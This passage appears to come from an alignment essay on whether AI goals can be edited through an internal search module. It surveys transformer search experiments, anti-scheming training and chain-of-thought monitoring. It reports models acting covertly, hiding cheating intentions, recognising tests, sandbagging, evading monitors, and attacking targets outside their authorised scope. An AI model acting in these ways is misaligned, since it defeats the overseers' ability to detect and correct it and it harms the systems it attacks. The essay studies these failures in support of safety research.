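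*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the network more guidance. Each time the network visits a node, it receives a noisy estimate of the reward available further down and a list of the node's children. Kim and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate several search algorithms in this setting, and the transformers matched the algorithms' success rates. But when an algorithm chose its next node by tracing a path down from the root, the transformer's probabilities for that choice often differed a lot from the algorithm's. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training examples left out the path from the root and because some of the differences were between nodes that could be visited in either order. Similar success rates therefore don't show that a network has learned the same search.

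A network that writes out its search can also scatter the record of that search across its text. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) compares depth-first search with breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest nodes before going further. In breadth-first search, the network can read its next node from a queue near the end of its text. In depth-first search, it has to use entries spread throughout the text to work out which of a node's children it has visited, and it often gets this wrong. Researchers who wanted to redirect a depth-first search partway through might have to change many of those entries, although they could read them without interpretability tools.

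### Will the systems that matter contain a search module?

Rohin Shah's main objection to Wentworth's proposal is that the AIs we should worry about will probably not contain retargetable search. He considers the claim that they will to be a very specific one about how intelligence works, and therefore unlikely before considering any evidence. He thinks people know very little about the structure of intelligence and that the arguments for search are too weak to make the claim much more likely. Search also takes more computation than heuristics, and developers select strongly for efficiency.

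Shah prefers methods that give some benefit even when interpretability tools are poor. One is debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges. If the tools can show only that certain neurons are active, a debater could still point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, and the judge could take this into account. Retargeting can't use such a partial finding, because it requires researchers to know where the goal is and how to write a new one. Shah acknowledges that, on some views of the risk, this advantage of debate might not lower the chance of catastrophe.

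Wentworth agreed that the choice between the methods depended on these points. He expects general-purpose search in capable systems because it is compact and can call itself on new subproblems. One commenter gave another reason to expect it. Proposing good plans may be most of the work, but an AI that can judge plans even slightly better than chance gets better results by comparing more of them. If plan quality followed a bell curve and the AI could judge it perfectly, the best of 100 plans would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Poor judgement would reduce the gain, but comparing plans would still be useful for almost any goal.

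Another LessWrong commenter expected a spectrum, with models using search for more things as they become more powerful and meet less familiar problems, where their heuristics apply less well. A model partway along might search in some contexts and rely on heuristics in others, so researchers could find a retargetable module and still control only some of the model's behaviour.

The experiments on multi-step search partly support both positions. They show that transformers can learn search that works beyond their training problems, as Wentworth would expect. But the transformers that Yang and colleagues studied get this generality from two simple attention heads and a record of past actions, with no goal input inside the network. General search in an AI's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the AI contains a search module to edit.

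### Could someone retarget an adult human?

Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human by editing the brain, while Wentworth thought it would basically work. Shah expects search to play a fairly small part in human behaviour compared with skills tuned to familiar situations. Wentworth points to how readily people accept new tasks.

That is good evidence that people can plan for new goals, but it doesn't show that one goal directs the rest. An employee who agrees to ship some books still has their own reasons for doing the job, such as the salary or loyalty to a colleague, and may refuse a task that conflicts with them. Assigning a task normally changes only a subgoal, whereas Wentworth proposes changing the outermost goal.

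People may not have an outermost goal. If surgeons could rewrite a parent's planning so that every deliberate plan aimed at building bridges, the parent might apply for engineering courses and still get up at night when the baby cried. Wentworth's prediction that a retargeted person would be single-minded depends on the new plans overriding such habits and emotions.

He also observed that many people, if pressed, aren't sure what goal to plan toward. This fits a mixture of habits and temporary goals better than a goal slot that is always filled. An AI trained on human writing may not have the same structure as a brain, so the comparison can't settle what researchers will find inside the AI. But it does show that a general ability to plan can exist alongside behaviour that no single edit to a goal would change.

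### Steering the goals that researchers can find

Partial steering means editing whichever goals and tendencies researchers can identify, without assuming they account for all the behaviour. For a mixture like the tree transformer, researchers could edit the goal at each step and also weaken one-step lookahead. But lookahead helps the network on long paths, so removing its bias would probably make it less accurate.

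If a model has several goals, researchers need to find each one and learn when it becomes active. A missed goal may matter more after the edit than before, because a goal that rarely affected behaviour could affect it more often once researchers have weakened the others. If the model has only heuristics, steering it means changing them one at a time.

*Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes monitoring the model for undesirable traits, which is more modest than steering because researchers have to recognise a trait but don't have to know how to replace it. They would list traits such as deceit and build detectors that go off whenever the model simulates a character with one of them. If a supervillain detector went off while the model was writing a comic, the system could ignore it, but if the model was planning a disarmament conference, the system would discard the text and start again.

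The detector needs to catch nearly every bad case, while false alarms matter less. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 replies come from an undesirable character. A detector that catches 99% of these misses one. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless replies, the system has to write 495 of them again, which takes time but causes no harm.

The method works less well for an AI that acts, because an email or a payment can't be discarded once sent. It also covers only traits that are visible within a forward pass, so it might miss a harmful plan made of many innocent-looking steps. If a person has to watch the detectors, the AI can't do anything that requires faster-than-human responses.

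### Training on behaviour

Developers can reward the behaviour they want and penalise the behaviour they don't, whatever the network's internal structure. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports one such attempt, made with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI trained two of its models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted, then measured how often they took covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

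These large improvements needed no search module. But some rare, serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. A network that behaves well only when it detects a test can get the same scores as one that always behaves well.

Even without this problem, testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without failing, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is given by:

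$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A goal edit would apply even in situations nobody had tested, provided that everything affecting behaviour went through the goal.

Training on behaviour is most suitable for an AI that relies on many heuristics, since researchers can't correct these at a single point. It is riskier for an AI with a hidden goal, because the AI might learn to look as if it had a different goal.

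### Building a system with a goal input

Developers could supply the search module themselves. An ordinary search program would store the goal and choose what to explore, and a language model would propose steps and estimate how promising they are. Anyone could then change the goal by changing one input to the program.

Kim and colleagues tested a combination of this kind on a task in which Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had to get from one academic paper to a target paper by following links between papers. They compared the model on its own with the model guided by an external search algorithm. They also fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on examples of successful searches.

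| System | Share of runs that found the best result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-8B with external search | 0.286 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with external search | 0.548 |

The reported uncertainty on each figure is about 0.07 or 0.08, so neither comparison clearly shows that external search helped. Fine-tuning helped much more. The links between papers were fixed, so the model didn't have to invent its options, but it did have to judge which ones were promising, and even a good search program can't do much if those judgements are poor.

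This is a problem for retargeting as well as for performance. If most of the system's ability comes from a model's learned judgements, changing the goal in the search program may leave those judgements tuned to the old goal, as with Stockfish's stored knowledge of chess. Researchers can put the new goal in the model's prompt, but then they have to trust the model to use it in every judgement, which the search program's explicit goal input was meant to guarantee.

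Developers could reduce this dependence by training on many different goals, including goals that change partway through a task, so that habits suited to one goal no longer help. They would still need to test the model on goals outside the training range. External search also faces a commercial obstacle. In this experiment the fine-tuned model without a search program did better than the original model with one, so a developer who cared only about performance might leave the program out. Kim and colleagues nevertheless suggest that external search may be more practical than teaching models to search internally, because the fine-tuned model with a search program scored highest.

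### Stating the goal in text and reading the reasoning

The simplest way to give a language model a goal is to write it in the prompt. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or other models can check whether the plan fits the goal. Checking works particularly well when the model searches in text, because much of the computation then passes through readable steps.

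A stated goal doesn't always control what a model does. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an attack on a target outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits before exceeding them. The behaviour became much less common when researchers told Astra that anything not on the list was out of scope, so the wording of the goal did affect what it did.

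Reading a model's reasoning can catch such cases. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often wrote openly about their plans to cheat on a task, and that another model could flag these plans. When OpenAI penalised the models for writing such thoughts, they still misbehaved in most cases but hid their intentions. Developers therefore can't freely use a model's written reasoning to train it and still rely on that reasoning to monitor it.

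Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. Financial Express reports that in some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra acted without writing any reasoning.

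These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to hide, not what it usually does. OpenAI also found it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra concealed messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. But the trend matters for any plan that relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI concludes that researchers also need other ways to audit alignment. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

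Models' reasoning may be less readable partly because of choices about design and cost. Inc. Russia describes OpenAI research that links less readable reasoning to architecture, training methods and savings on computation, as well as to greater ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes perform as well as a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but the extra text costs money.

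A change in architecture could also move search back inside the network. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until models reasoned without readable text. Looping also weakens Ivan Vendrov's objection to Wentworth's recursion argument, because a looped transformer reuses its weights. Looping could therefore make an internal search module more likely as well as making written reasoning less informative, although nobody has shown that Astra contains such a module.

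### Is an AI without a search module safer?

A planner that looks for the highest-scoring plan may exploit mistakes in its goal. An AI that has only heuristics and no search module avoids this danger because it has no such score to maximise. If one of its heuristics is wrong, the damage may be limited to the situations where that heuristic applies. In unfamiliar situations, the AI may become incompetent instead of competently pursuing the wrong thing.

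A single goal input could also help people who want to misuse an AI. If researchers can replace its goal with "do what the user intends", someone who steals the model can use the same method to give it a harmful goal. An AI whose behaviour depends on thousands of separate habits would take more work to redirect.

However, a model without a search module could be harder to correct. If an assistant flatters its users because it searches for ways to get high ratings, changing the goal should remove the flattery, along with other tricks for getting good ratings that nobody has noticed yet. If the assistant instead has separate habits of praising poems, agreeing about politics and playing down errors in code, researchers have to find and correct each one, and they learn very little about the third from fixing the first two.

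Researchers would also have trouble showing that there was no search module, since a failed edit doesn't rule one out. Treating the failure as good news would be dangerous if the AI had a goal they hadn't found.

The safety benefit also depends on the AI being less capable, but an AI can be capable without representing its goal. The network that Yang and colleagues trained had no internal representation of where its goal was, yet it searched whole trees until it found the leaf that the environment rewarded. People can control such a system by controlling what the environment rewards, but this is much harder outside a laboratory, where an AI may get feedback from users, websites and other AIs. If two AIs are equally capable, the one without a search module avoids having a wrong objective in one place, but only because its objective is spread across places that are hard to inspect, including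 some outside the network.
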